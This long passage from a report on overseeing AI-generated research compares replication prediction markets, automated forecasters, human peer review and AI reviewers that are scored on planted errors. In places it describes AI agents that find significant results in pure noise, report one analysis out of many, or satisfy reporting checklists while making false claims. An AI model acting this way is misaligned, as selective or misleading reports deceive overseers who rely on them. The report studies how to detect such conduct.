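Traders know things that a p-value leaves out. According to Replication Index, when both the price and the p-value rule are used to predict outcomes in Gordon and colleagues' data, each improves the prediction. But traders can also miss published evidence. In Many Labs 2, they gave a 72% chance of replication to a finding about how the order of questions affects people's answers about marriage and life satisfaction. A 2005 literature review had already shown that the effect was much smaller than the original study suggested, and the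 replication failed.

Charles Twardy, a member of the Replication Markets team, wrote in 2021 that an accuracy of 80% to 90% should be possible. He noted that the early markets were one-off events, so forecasters never got feedback to learn from. The SCORE forecasters mostly didn't get any either, because replications took a year or more, so Twardy's idea remains untested.

Some errors are unavoidable because the result of a replication depends partly on luck. Suppose half of the claims are true and the replications have 90% power. Someone who knew which claims were true would still predict only about 94% of the results correctly, or 81% if the power were 65%. Luck could explain part of the gap between 70% and a perfect score, but not most of it unless the replications had quite low power.

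### A forecast of replication is not a forecast of truth

A replication market rewards people for predicting the replication's result, even if the replication shares a flaw with the original study. A trader who thinks a workshop only teaches employees which answers look good should doubt the claim that it reduces prejudice, but still buy shares that the result will replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which more people drop out of one group than the other. The resulting bias can recur in every repetition.

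Even without such flaws, a price is not the probability that a claim is true. If π is that probability, and a false claim has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the original direction, then

chance of replication = power × π + 0.025 × (1 − π)

A market price of 0.62 for a successful replication implies that the claim has a 68% chance of being true if the replication has 90% power, but a 95% chance if it has only 65% power. An overseer who reads the price directly as the chance of truth would underestimate that chance in both cases. The overseer could instead ask forecasters to predict the result of a hypothetical, very large replication, and ask separately whether the study measures what it is supposed to. Reviewers would have to answer the second question, because it has no outcome for traders to bet on.

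### Claims written by AI systems

All of these studies asked people to forecast whether claims written by human researchers would replicate. The forecasters' accuracy may not carry over to claims written by AI systems, because some of the clues they use could become less reliable.

A p-value threshold that worked well for published psychology could let through many false claims from an AI agent that searches hard for significant results. Gunsilius and colleagues gave AI agents pure noise to analyze, and the agents found significant results about as often as someone running 15 to 76 independent tests would. A single test on noise has a 0.5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.005. With 15 tests, the chance of at least one such result is 7%, and with 76 it is 32%. The reputation of a field or laboratory may also be less informative when the same AI model writes papers in every field.

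An overseer might be able to give forecasters better information about AI research than they usually have about human research. If the system records every analysis it runs, forecasters can see how many it tried before choosing one. None of the human forecasters described here had such a record.

The base rate may be a bigger problem. In the market studies with known replication rates, average forecasts were always between 56% and 75%, while actual rates ranged from 38% to 66%. Forecasters seem to start by assuming that somewhat more than half of findings will replicate. If only 20% of a system's claims would replicate and people still gave them an average probability of 60%, they could still rank the claims just as well, but their probabilities would be far too high to act on. The overseer would have to try to replicate some of that system's claims to learn how much to correct the forecasts.

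## How well machines forecast replications

Automated forecasts cost so little that an overseer could get one for every claim, which is impractical with human forecasters. So far, the typical automated system ranks claims better than chance but less well than the people who made forecasts for SCORE. Its small advantage over always forecasting 50% shrank when the claims came from a new field.

### Early predictors

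The first results were encouraging. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on data from four replication projects. They used cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a model to some of the studies and testing it on the rest, with different studies held out each time. The models were right 70% of the time, with an AUC of 0.77, about as good as the prediction markets.

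Cross-validation only works if the test studies are new to the model. Youyou and colleagues later trained a model on the text of 388 studies with known replication results and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023), an attempt by other researchers to repeat this work, reports that some papers appeared twice in the training data. If one copy is in the training group and the other in the test group, the model can get credit for remembering the answer.

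They also found that the model's predictions correlated with writing style, which doesn't cause a finding to replicate. Style might still be a useful clue if careful researchers write differently from careless ones. But it wouldn't help an overseer checking claims that all come from one AI system, since that system can write up a false finding in the same style as a true one.

Another early system, a prediction market whose traders were all bots, was right in about 90% of its forecasts. However, it gave forecasts for only 68 of 192 papers, according to Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences. If it had guessed at random on the others, its overall accuracy would have been about 64%.

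### SCORE's automated systems

Adam Russell, who came up with the idea for SCORE at DARPA, imagined a kind of credit score for science, The New York Times reports. Three teams tried to build one. Penn State's system, Synthetic Markets, had bots trade on whether each claim would replicate. The other two were MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, and A+, from Two Six Technologies. Between them, the systems also used models of measurable features of papers, reasoning over a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) and analysis of the structure of a paper's argument.

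Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that none of the systems could predict which claims would replicate. The teams had few replication outcomes to learn from, so they designed the systems to predict human experts' forecasts. The overall distribution of the systems' forecasts matched that of the experts' forecasts modestly well. A system can achieve this without any skill at judging individual claims, because it can learn that experts usually give a claim about a 60% chance of replicating without learning which claims they give 80%.

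### Bots and people in one market

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could improve a bot market by trading in it. Each bot represents one past study. If that study replicated, the bot buys shares in a new claim's success, and if it didn't, the bot buys shares in the claim's failure. A bot trades only when the new claim is similar enough to its study on 41 features, such as the statistical evidence, the authors and the journal. During training, profitable bots survive and produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

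The team trained the bots on 402 replication outcomes, 252 of them from psychology. In April 2023 they ran markets on 30 SCORE claims from six fields, and 97 researchers took part. SCORE had not yet published the outcomes, so nobody could look them up.

| Market | Claims | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 30 | 17 (57%) | 0.249 |
| Bots and people | 30 | 16 (53%) | 0.246 |
| People only | 15 | 9 (60%) | 0.244 |

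These figures are calculated from the final prices. All three Brier scores are almost the same as the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. The bots' prices ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76, so the bot market in effect forecast that every claim would replicate. Claims that replicated had slightly higher bot prices on average, with an AUC of 0.62, but 30 claims are too few to rule out luck.

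Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets mostly matched or beat the bots. They compared the average absolute gap between price and outcome, which was 0.45 for the mixed markets and 0.47 for the bots. This measure rewards overconfidence. Giving every claim a 100% chance would have scored 0.43, better than either market.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the largest test so far, a public competition. Teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes as training data, then a set of new claims to forecast. Each claim came with its text, the paper's metadata and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The Center scored the forecasts against replication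 outcomes it had not yet published.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat always saying 50% | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points (78% and 33%) | 32 points (61% and 29%) |

The first two rounds used SCORE claims, and the third used claims from a separate project on health behaviour. The comparison overstates how well the teams forecast, because it uses each team's best set of forecasts, which the Center could identify only after it knew the outcomes.

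The failure in round 1 is surprising because the teams had most of the p-values, and a simple p-value rule had nearly matched the human markets in earlier projects. One possible reason is that the findings in those projects came mostly from experiments, while many SCORE claims come from large surveys and public datasets, where tiny p-values are common even when the interpretation is wrong.

Before round 2, the Center gave the teams the outcomes from round 1. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in round 1 to 0.66 in round 2, and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The human forecasts in SCORE had a median AUC of 0.76, though for a different set of claims.

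### What a Brier score is made of

To find out why the scores changed, the Center split them into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

*Uncertainty* is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It measures how hard the task is, and is highest when half of the claims replicate. The other two parts use groups of claims that received the same forecast. *Resolution* is the average squared difference between each group's replication rate and the base rate, so it is high when the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't. *Calibration error* is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and its replication rate.

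Suppose a system gives 50 claims a 70% chance of replicating and another 50 claims a 40% chance, and exactly those shares replicate. The base rate is 55%, so uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Each group's rate is 15 percentage points from the base rate, so resolution is 0.15², or 0.0225. The calibration error is zero, so the Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.225.

Suppose the system makes the same forecasts in a new field, where 60% of the first group and 30% of the second replicate. Uncertainty and resolution are the same as before, but every forecast is 10 percentage points too high. This raises the Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01, to 0.235.

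Uncertainty was nearly identical in all three rounds of the challenge (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249), so by that measure the task did not become easier or harder. In round 1, about half of the claims replicated regardless of their forecasts. Resolution was therefore close to zero, and departing from 50% only added calibration error, so every team did worse than a constant forecast. Resolution and calibration both improved in round 2. In round 3 resolution fell a little, but the Center for Open Science thinks worse calibration may have mattered more. The claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than the forecasts implied.

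The Center suggests that the teams had learned to expect the replication rates of the first two rounds, which were higher than the 46% in round 3. But a 9-point difference in replication rates adds only about 0.008 to a Brier score, so it can't explain the worst results. Overconfidence about the top-rated claims was probably a larger problem. The difference in rates may also be due to chance, since 46% of 41 claims is compatible with a true rate between 32% and 61%.

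By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated system with an AUC of 0.66 would have a Brier score of about 0.23, only 0.02 better than always forecasting 50%. That gain is so small that forecasts typically 14 percentage points off would cancel it. The Center for Open Science wants systems to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone treats automated forecasting as a workable way to evaluate research. By the same rough calculation, that would take an AUC of about 0.76, even with perfect calibration.

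A top rating is therefore only modest evidence for the overseer. Being in the top-rated fifth multiplied a claim's odds of replicating by about 2.9 in round 2 and 1.8 in round 3. If one claim in five would replicate, a top rating would raise the chance from 20% to 42% using the round 2 figure, or to 31% using the round 3 figure. Both are far below the 75% the overseer needed before acting. A low rating roughly halves the odds, so the ratings could still help decide which claims to replicate.

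Some forecasting errors arise because the replication outcomes used to judge the forecasts are themselves unreliable. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reports a numerical study modelled on SCORE and finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether the replication succeeded. Systems trained on such outcomes therefore learn partly from noise.

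### When the model has read the answer

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. This is a serious problem for replication forecasts because people have discussed the best-known replication projects online for years. If a language model has memorized the outcomes of 40% of the studies in a test and correctly forecasts 60% of the others, it will score 76%. On new claims it would be right only 60% of the time, so its test score could be mistaken for expert forecasting.

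*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used language models to simulate the participants in psychology experiments. Findings that had failed to replicate with people rarely appeared in the simulated data, while some that had replicated did. These results are promising but uncertain, because the simulations may reflect something real about human behaviour, or the models may have been trained on reports of the replications.

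Instructing a model to use only knowledge from before a cutoff date doesn't help, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found in a test of nine models on 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff. Restricting a model's web searches to older pages is also unreliable. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a date-restricted search returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the question only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

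Contamination can also make newer models look like better forecasters, because their training data includes more of the outcomes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models on 208 prediction-market questions but could treat only 94 as uncontaminated. SCORE's outcomes were a fair test until they were published in April 2026, but models trained since then may have them in their training data.

### Forecasts of new results

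The safest test uses results that appeared after the model's training ended. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked language models to forecast effects from the public plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. The models had no web access. Vivalt also excluded papers with any earlier public findings, which was necessary because the models had recognised some of those results.

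The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on papers from May 2026 onwards. After subtracting the studies' own chance error, Vivalt found an average squared error of 0.0145. The table converts this to the workshop's prejudice scale and gives the size of a two-group study with the same chance error.

| Forecast | Typical error | Equivalent study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4 points | 280 people |
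| The average effect in the other papers | 3.6 points | 120 people |
| No effect, every time | 3.9 points | 100 people |

For estimating an effect, a GPT-6 Astra forecast based on the study plan was about as informative as running a study of 280 people. Most effects in the sample were small, so even forecasting zero every time was as informative as a study of 100 people. These figures come from only 19 papers. Still, the model clearly added information, and its 80% prediction intervals contained roughly 80% of the results.

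An overseer could use such a forecast to correct a claimed effect. Suppose the model reads the plan for the workshop study and forecasts a reduction of 1 point, and the study then finds a reduction of 6. If the forecast is as accurate as those in Vivalt's sample, weighting the two numbers by their precision gives about 3 points. This corrects only for chance, not bias.

In Vivalt's test, the models forecast the size of an effect from a plan, whereas the teams in the replication challenge judged claims that had already passed a significance test. Published positive findings have all passed such a test, which removes many of the easy cases. A model that forecasts effect sizes well therefore won't necessarily judge published findings well.

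Language models can also forecast experiments on AI itself. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 AI-proposed changes to machine-learning programs. They had five models predict how each change would affect the program's score, and compared the predictions with the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the outcomes (an R² of 0.49). Its R² ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across tasks, so an overseer could not assume that a model that forecasts well in one area would also do so in another.

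Figures from Bansal and colleagues imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change averaged only about 80% of it, so an overseer should shrink such predictions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, but the largest outcomes will nearly always exceed an imperfect forecast. Forecasts by the three models that had proposed the ideas were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for the others'.

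Forecasts made before the results exist avoid contamination altogether. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, due to open in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes, will collect forecasts of randomised trials that are still under way. The organisers will drop any trial whose results are shared before the March 2027 deadline and score forecasts of the rest as results come out during the year. The winners won't be announced until January 2028, and by then newer models will probably have replaced many of those that made the first forecasts.

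## How accurate human peer reviewers are

Peer reviewers, unlike forecasters, are supposed to find out what is wrong with a claim. A journal or conference sends each manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who write comments and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. An editor then decides. An overseer could commission the same kind of review for an AI system's papers. How much it would help depends on how many flaws reviewers find, how often they agree, and whether their verdicts predict what later happens to a paper. The evidence is discouraging on each point, partly because journals ask reviewers to do much more than check whether a claim is true.

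### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a known flaw that researchers put into a paper to measure whether reviewers find it. It supplies the ground truth that ordinary reviews lack. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-study package and the rest received no training.

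| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Self-study | Training day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, before any training | about 2.6 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Second paper, 2–3 months after training | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Third paper, about 6 months later | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant by the third paper. Although Schroter and colleagues thought the papers were so poor that reviewers should have rejected them, about a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second one.

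Reviewers found some errors much more often than others. A later analysis of the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that biased randomisation was the error they caught most often. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Reviewers may notice more errors than they list. *The Peer Review Process* recounts an earlier BMJ test in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of those reviewers, recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller review, but they never asked. She suspects that many others also stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper.

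Some reviewers must have missed errors because they stopped looking after finding a fatal flaw. That can't explain the most worrying misses, which came from reviewers who did not recommend rejection and so had no such reason to stop. In the later BMJ trial, fewer than 40% of these reviewers noticed the biased randomisation, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection.

Readers also miss errors when finding them is their only task. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of a published heart study. The study contained 39, including percentages that were impossible for the number of patients. Readers missed 95% of them on average, and 62% of readers found none. Half of the participants were medical students and the typical reader spent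 only 20 minutes, but even published researchers who spent at least that long found only 11.5%. The next section covers similar tests of AI reviewers.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose half of an AI system's papers contain a certain serious flaw, and a reviewer notices it in 30% of those papers and never reports it in the others. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that a paper has the flaw falls only from 50% to 41%. Three such reviewers working independently would catch the flaw 66% of the time, so three clean reviews would lower the chance to 26%.

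Reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, so adding more of them helps less than it would if they missed flaws independently. If half of the flaws are easy, with a 50% chance that a reviewer notices each one, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, one reviewer finds 30% of the flaws on average and three find 57%. Three would find 66% if every flaw had the same 30% chance of being noticed. If a paper has a 50% chance of containing a particular hard flaw, three clean reviews lower that chance only to 42%. In Cole's study, none of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient had a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

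A specific criticism is much more useful than a review that finds no problems, because someone can check it. If a reviewer writes that the workshop's two groups differed in prejudice before it began, the overseer can look at the data. Large numbers of readers can also find things that specialists overlook. Cole's 260 readers performed poorly as individuals, but together they found two contradictions that the research team had missed despite long study.

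### Kinder treatment for positive results

Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested whether reviewers judge a study's methods by its results. They wrote two versions of a report on a randomised trial, with identical methods sections, and sent them to 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals. One version reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between the groups.

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports that reviewers were more likely to recommend the version of a paper with a positive outcome. They also gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. The bias therefore affected their search for flaws as well as their recommendations.

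This is a bad bias for an overseer of AI research to have, because AI agents can often find a significant result in pure noise, as Gunsilius and colleagues showed, and reviewers would then examine that result less critically than an honestly reported null result. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* discusses one remedy, which is to withhold the results from reviewers. An overseer could have reviewers judge the question and methods first, then release the results so that they can check the numbers and conclusions.

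### Two committees, one paper

The best evidence on agreement between reviewers comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which in 2014 and 2021 sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

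| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees did better than chance, but rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Disagreement did not grow between the two experiments, although submissions rose more than fivefold.

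Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the people who had led the disagreeing committees, and in 48% of the answers they said the paper could have gone either way. Counting such borderline cases as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16%. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

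The two NeurIPS committees disagreed most about which papers deserved a talk or special mention. One chose 29 of the 882 papers, the other chose 25, and three papers were on both lists. An overseer who used review scores to choose the best 20 of 1,000 claims should therefore expect the list to depend heavily on who the reviewers were.

Arbitrary decisions also reward submitting in bulk. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. If an AI system wrote 20 papers of that quality, an average of three would be accepted. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can report the acceptances and never mention the rejections. An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer also discloses how many papers it submitted.

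### How disagreement limits accuracy

If each paper has one correct verdict, then one of the two committees was wrong whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on 23% of papers, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%. It could have been much higher, because they may also have agreed on wrong verdicts.

Review scores give a limit for individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence split the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* into three parts:

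score = f<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the opinion of the paper that all reviewers share, b<sub>j</sub> is the reviewer's general generosity, and e<sub>ij</sub> is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. In 2014 their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After we correct for generosity, about half of the remaining variance comes from the shared opinion, so two reviewers' corrected scores for the same paper should have a correlation of about 0.50.

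The correlation between a typical reviewer's score and anything outside the review, such as whether the claim is true, cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between reviewers, which is about 0.71 here. A reviewer would reach this limit only if the opinion that reviewers share correlated perfectly with the truth. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises the limit to 0.87, because their individual differences partly cancel out, and averaging ten raises it to 0.95.

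Even these limits are probably too high. If half of the variation were shared, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75. They actually correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, which puts the limit for a whole committee at roughly 0.75. Reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and may adjust their scores to match, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they are.

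Averaging does not correct mistakes that reviewers share, such as a preference for positive results. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistency, because if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better that they don't always reject the same kind of paper.

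### Whether the verdicts predict anything

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

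The contrast between 0.22 and 0.05 is probably smaller than it looks. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when the scores in a sample are similar. By a rough calculation, this narrower range alone would reduce 0.22 to about 0.15 among the accepted papers. That is still above 0.05, so reviewers may well be worse at judging good papers, but the evidence is not strong.

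The same difficulty affects grant reviews. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) states that nobody had yet shown that scores at the US National Institutes of Health predict a project's success. Comparing scores with later publications wouldn't settle the question, because the agency funds few applications with poor scores, doesn't choose those few at random, and asks applicants to fix the problems reviewers find.

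Citations measure influence, and a false claim can be influential, so replication is the more relevant outcome for an overseer. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* compares citation counts and journal impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) with the results of 190 replications, 42% of which succeeded. Neither was a reliable guide to the quality of the research, so publication in a famous journal adds little reason to trust a claim.

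It isn't clear how much passing peer review should increase trust in a claim. The COVID-19 claims in the forecasting project, which no journal had yet reviewed, replicated 66% of the time, compared with 55% for SCORE's published claims. This comparison gives no sign that review has a large benefit, but it doesn't show that review is useless, because the topics differed and researchers retested only 29 of the COVID-19 claims.

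Some flaws that reviewers miss do predict retraction. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compares retracted trial reports with unretracted ones from the same journals. Three scientists counted the contradictions in 50 papers of each kind without knowing which were which. Retraction Watch's *Can you spot the signs of retraction?* (2015) reports that the odds of retraction were 5.7 times as high for papers with at least one contradiction, although the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 14. Many of these contradictions are simple arithmetic errors. In a group of 200 patients, for example, each patient is 0.5% of the total, so a figure of 31.2% can't be right. Software can check for such errors in every paper, and an overseer shouldn't rely on people to do it.

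### What reviewers are asked to do

Defenders of peer review can fairly say that these tests set too high a standard for it. According to *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, reviewers are supposed to check whether the conclusions are valid, help the authors improve the paper, assess its originality and interest, and judge whether it suits the journal. Two reviewers can therefore agree that a claim is true but disagree about whether it will interest readers.

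The NeurIPS data fit this explanation. In 2014, the two committees' scores for potential impact had a correlation of only 0.27, about half the correlation for overall quality. Some of the gap may exist because the impact score had only two possible values. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately. An overseer who wants to know whether a claim is true can ask reviewers only about that.

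Reviewers also have little time and little information. Those in the BMJ trial took about two hours per paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* notes that reviewers seldom get the data or the code, so they can't check the most important parts of the analysis. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. The results therefore describe a brief, unpaid reading of a manuscript, not the best that human experts can do. A later section covers a more demanding test, in which Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers who had spent months on a question to grade AI agents' papers about it.

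An overseer can give reviewers the data, the code and a record of every analysis, and can pay for more of their time. Choosing better reviewers should also help. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that editors' ratings of reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* correlated at 0.53 with the reviewers' ability to find planted errors. Authors are worse judges. In one experiment in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, they rated reviews that recommended acceptance 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than reviews that recommended rejection. It would be safer to pick reviewers by how many planted errors they find.

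### Beginners with a checklist

Another approach is to give reviewers a narrower task. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested COBPeer, an online checklist for reports of randomised trials. It covers eight types of information, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what harms occurred. Reviewers also use it to check whether the researchers switched their primary outcome, the main result they had said in advance they would measure. In the workshop study, for example, the researchers might have planned to measure prejudice but reported job satisfaction because that result looked better.

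The researchers recruited 119 people who had never reviewed a trial, trained them online and gave each one a manuscript that had already been through ordinary peer review. Pairs of experienced reviewers set the correct answers. Of the 1,071 items across all manuscripts, 421 had a problem.

| | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 352 of 421 (84%) | 80 of 421 (19%) |
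| False alarms | 241 of 650 (37%) | 131 of 650 (20%) |
| Flags that were correct | 59% | 38% |
| Items judged correctly | 71% | 56% |

The beginners found more than four times as many problems as the usual reviewers, but they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Their *specificity*, the share of sound items that a reviewer leaves alone, was 63%, compared with 80% for the usual reviewers.

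Because 39% of all items had a problem, random flags would have been correct 39% of the time, and the usual reviewers' flags were correct about as often. Someone who never flagged anything would have judged 61% of the items correctly, which is more than the usual reviewers did. The comparison is harsh, because nobody had asked these reviewers to check the nine items, and the researchers counted silence as approval. However, each manuscript had an average of 2.5 usual reviewers and only one beginner.

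The checklist worked best on questions with a definite answer. For trial registration, the beginners found 89% of the problems and wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound reports. For harms, they found 97% of the problems but also flagged 92% of the sound reports, so a flag was almost no evidence of a problem. They caught switched outcomes in 22 of the 36 papers that had them and raised false alarms on 19 of the other 83, while the usual reviewers caught four and raised two false alarms. Switching outcomes is a sign of the flexible analysis that inflates published effects, so catching 18 more cases seems worth 17 extra false alarms if someone can check each one quickly.

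Chauvin and colleagues propose a two-stage review in which beginners check the reporting and experts concentrate on what needs expertise. If an expert also checked the beginners' flags, the expert would look at 593 items instead of 1,071 but miss 16% of the problems. They have not tested the full process. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a trial in which an additional review based on reporting guidelines may have improved papers slightly, but the result was inconclusive.

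A paper can report every item on a checklist and still make a false claim, and an AI system that knows the checklist can learn to supply all of them. The overseer would need to check each item against the system's records, not just confirm that it appears in the paper.

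## How accurate AI reviewers are

An overseer could have an AI system review every claim, because a review can cost less than a dollar. In recent tests, the best AI reviewers found 70% to 80% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers. The human reviewers in the BMJ trial found about 29% before training, although in different papers with different errors. AI reviewers did much worse at judging whether a study's design was sound. Part of that gap may come from the tests, because researchers know which errors they planted, but most tests of overall judgement have to use human opinions as the answer key.

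### Planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made later ones harder to find, partly by deleting text. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Eleven systems then reviewed the papers, and an AI judge checked which of their comments matched a planted error.

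| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink (commercial reviewer) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial reviewer) | 30 | 125 | subscription |
| All eleven systems pooled | 93 | – | – |

At these prices, GPT-5.5 could review all of the overseer's 1,000 claims for $300.

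All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. A careful reviewer would have asked whether anything had been left out. A reviewer can spot a wrong number by comparing it with another number in the paper, but has to know what a complete paper contains to notice that a statement is missing. This weakness matters for AI research because an agent that tries 50 analyses and reports only one makes the same kind of omission.

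Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, about seven of which matched planted errors. The other comments may describe real flaws in the original papers or flaws that don't exist. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so they may have caught more partly because they commented less selectively.

The detection rate was similar outside psychology. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best system, GPT-5.5 combined with OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the errors in a set of 24 papers. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary so that the model can compare distant passages. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt caught 59.8%.

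The combined system caught 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis but only 47% of the small changes to equations and numbers. Some of those small changes may not have been real errors. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, and the doubtful ones were mostly altered numbers and factual claims.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, and had the systems review clean copies too. The highest detection rates were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms were clearly false, according to AI judges and software checks, but among criticisms of the mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics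 and 67% in machine learning. The true rates may be higher, because the count left out vague criticisms and did not treat ambiguous ones as false.

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence request for a referee report, the detection rates of three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points. The instructions also made a large difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 29% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 61% with detailed instructions. With the detailed instructions, it wrote programs to recheck the numbers instead of only reading the paper and replying.

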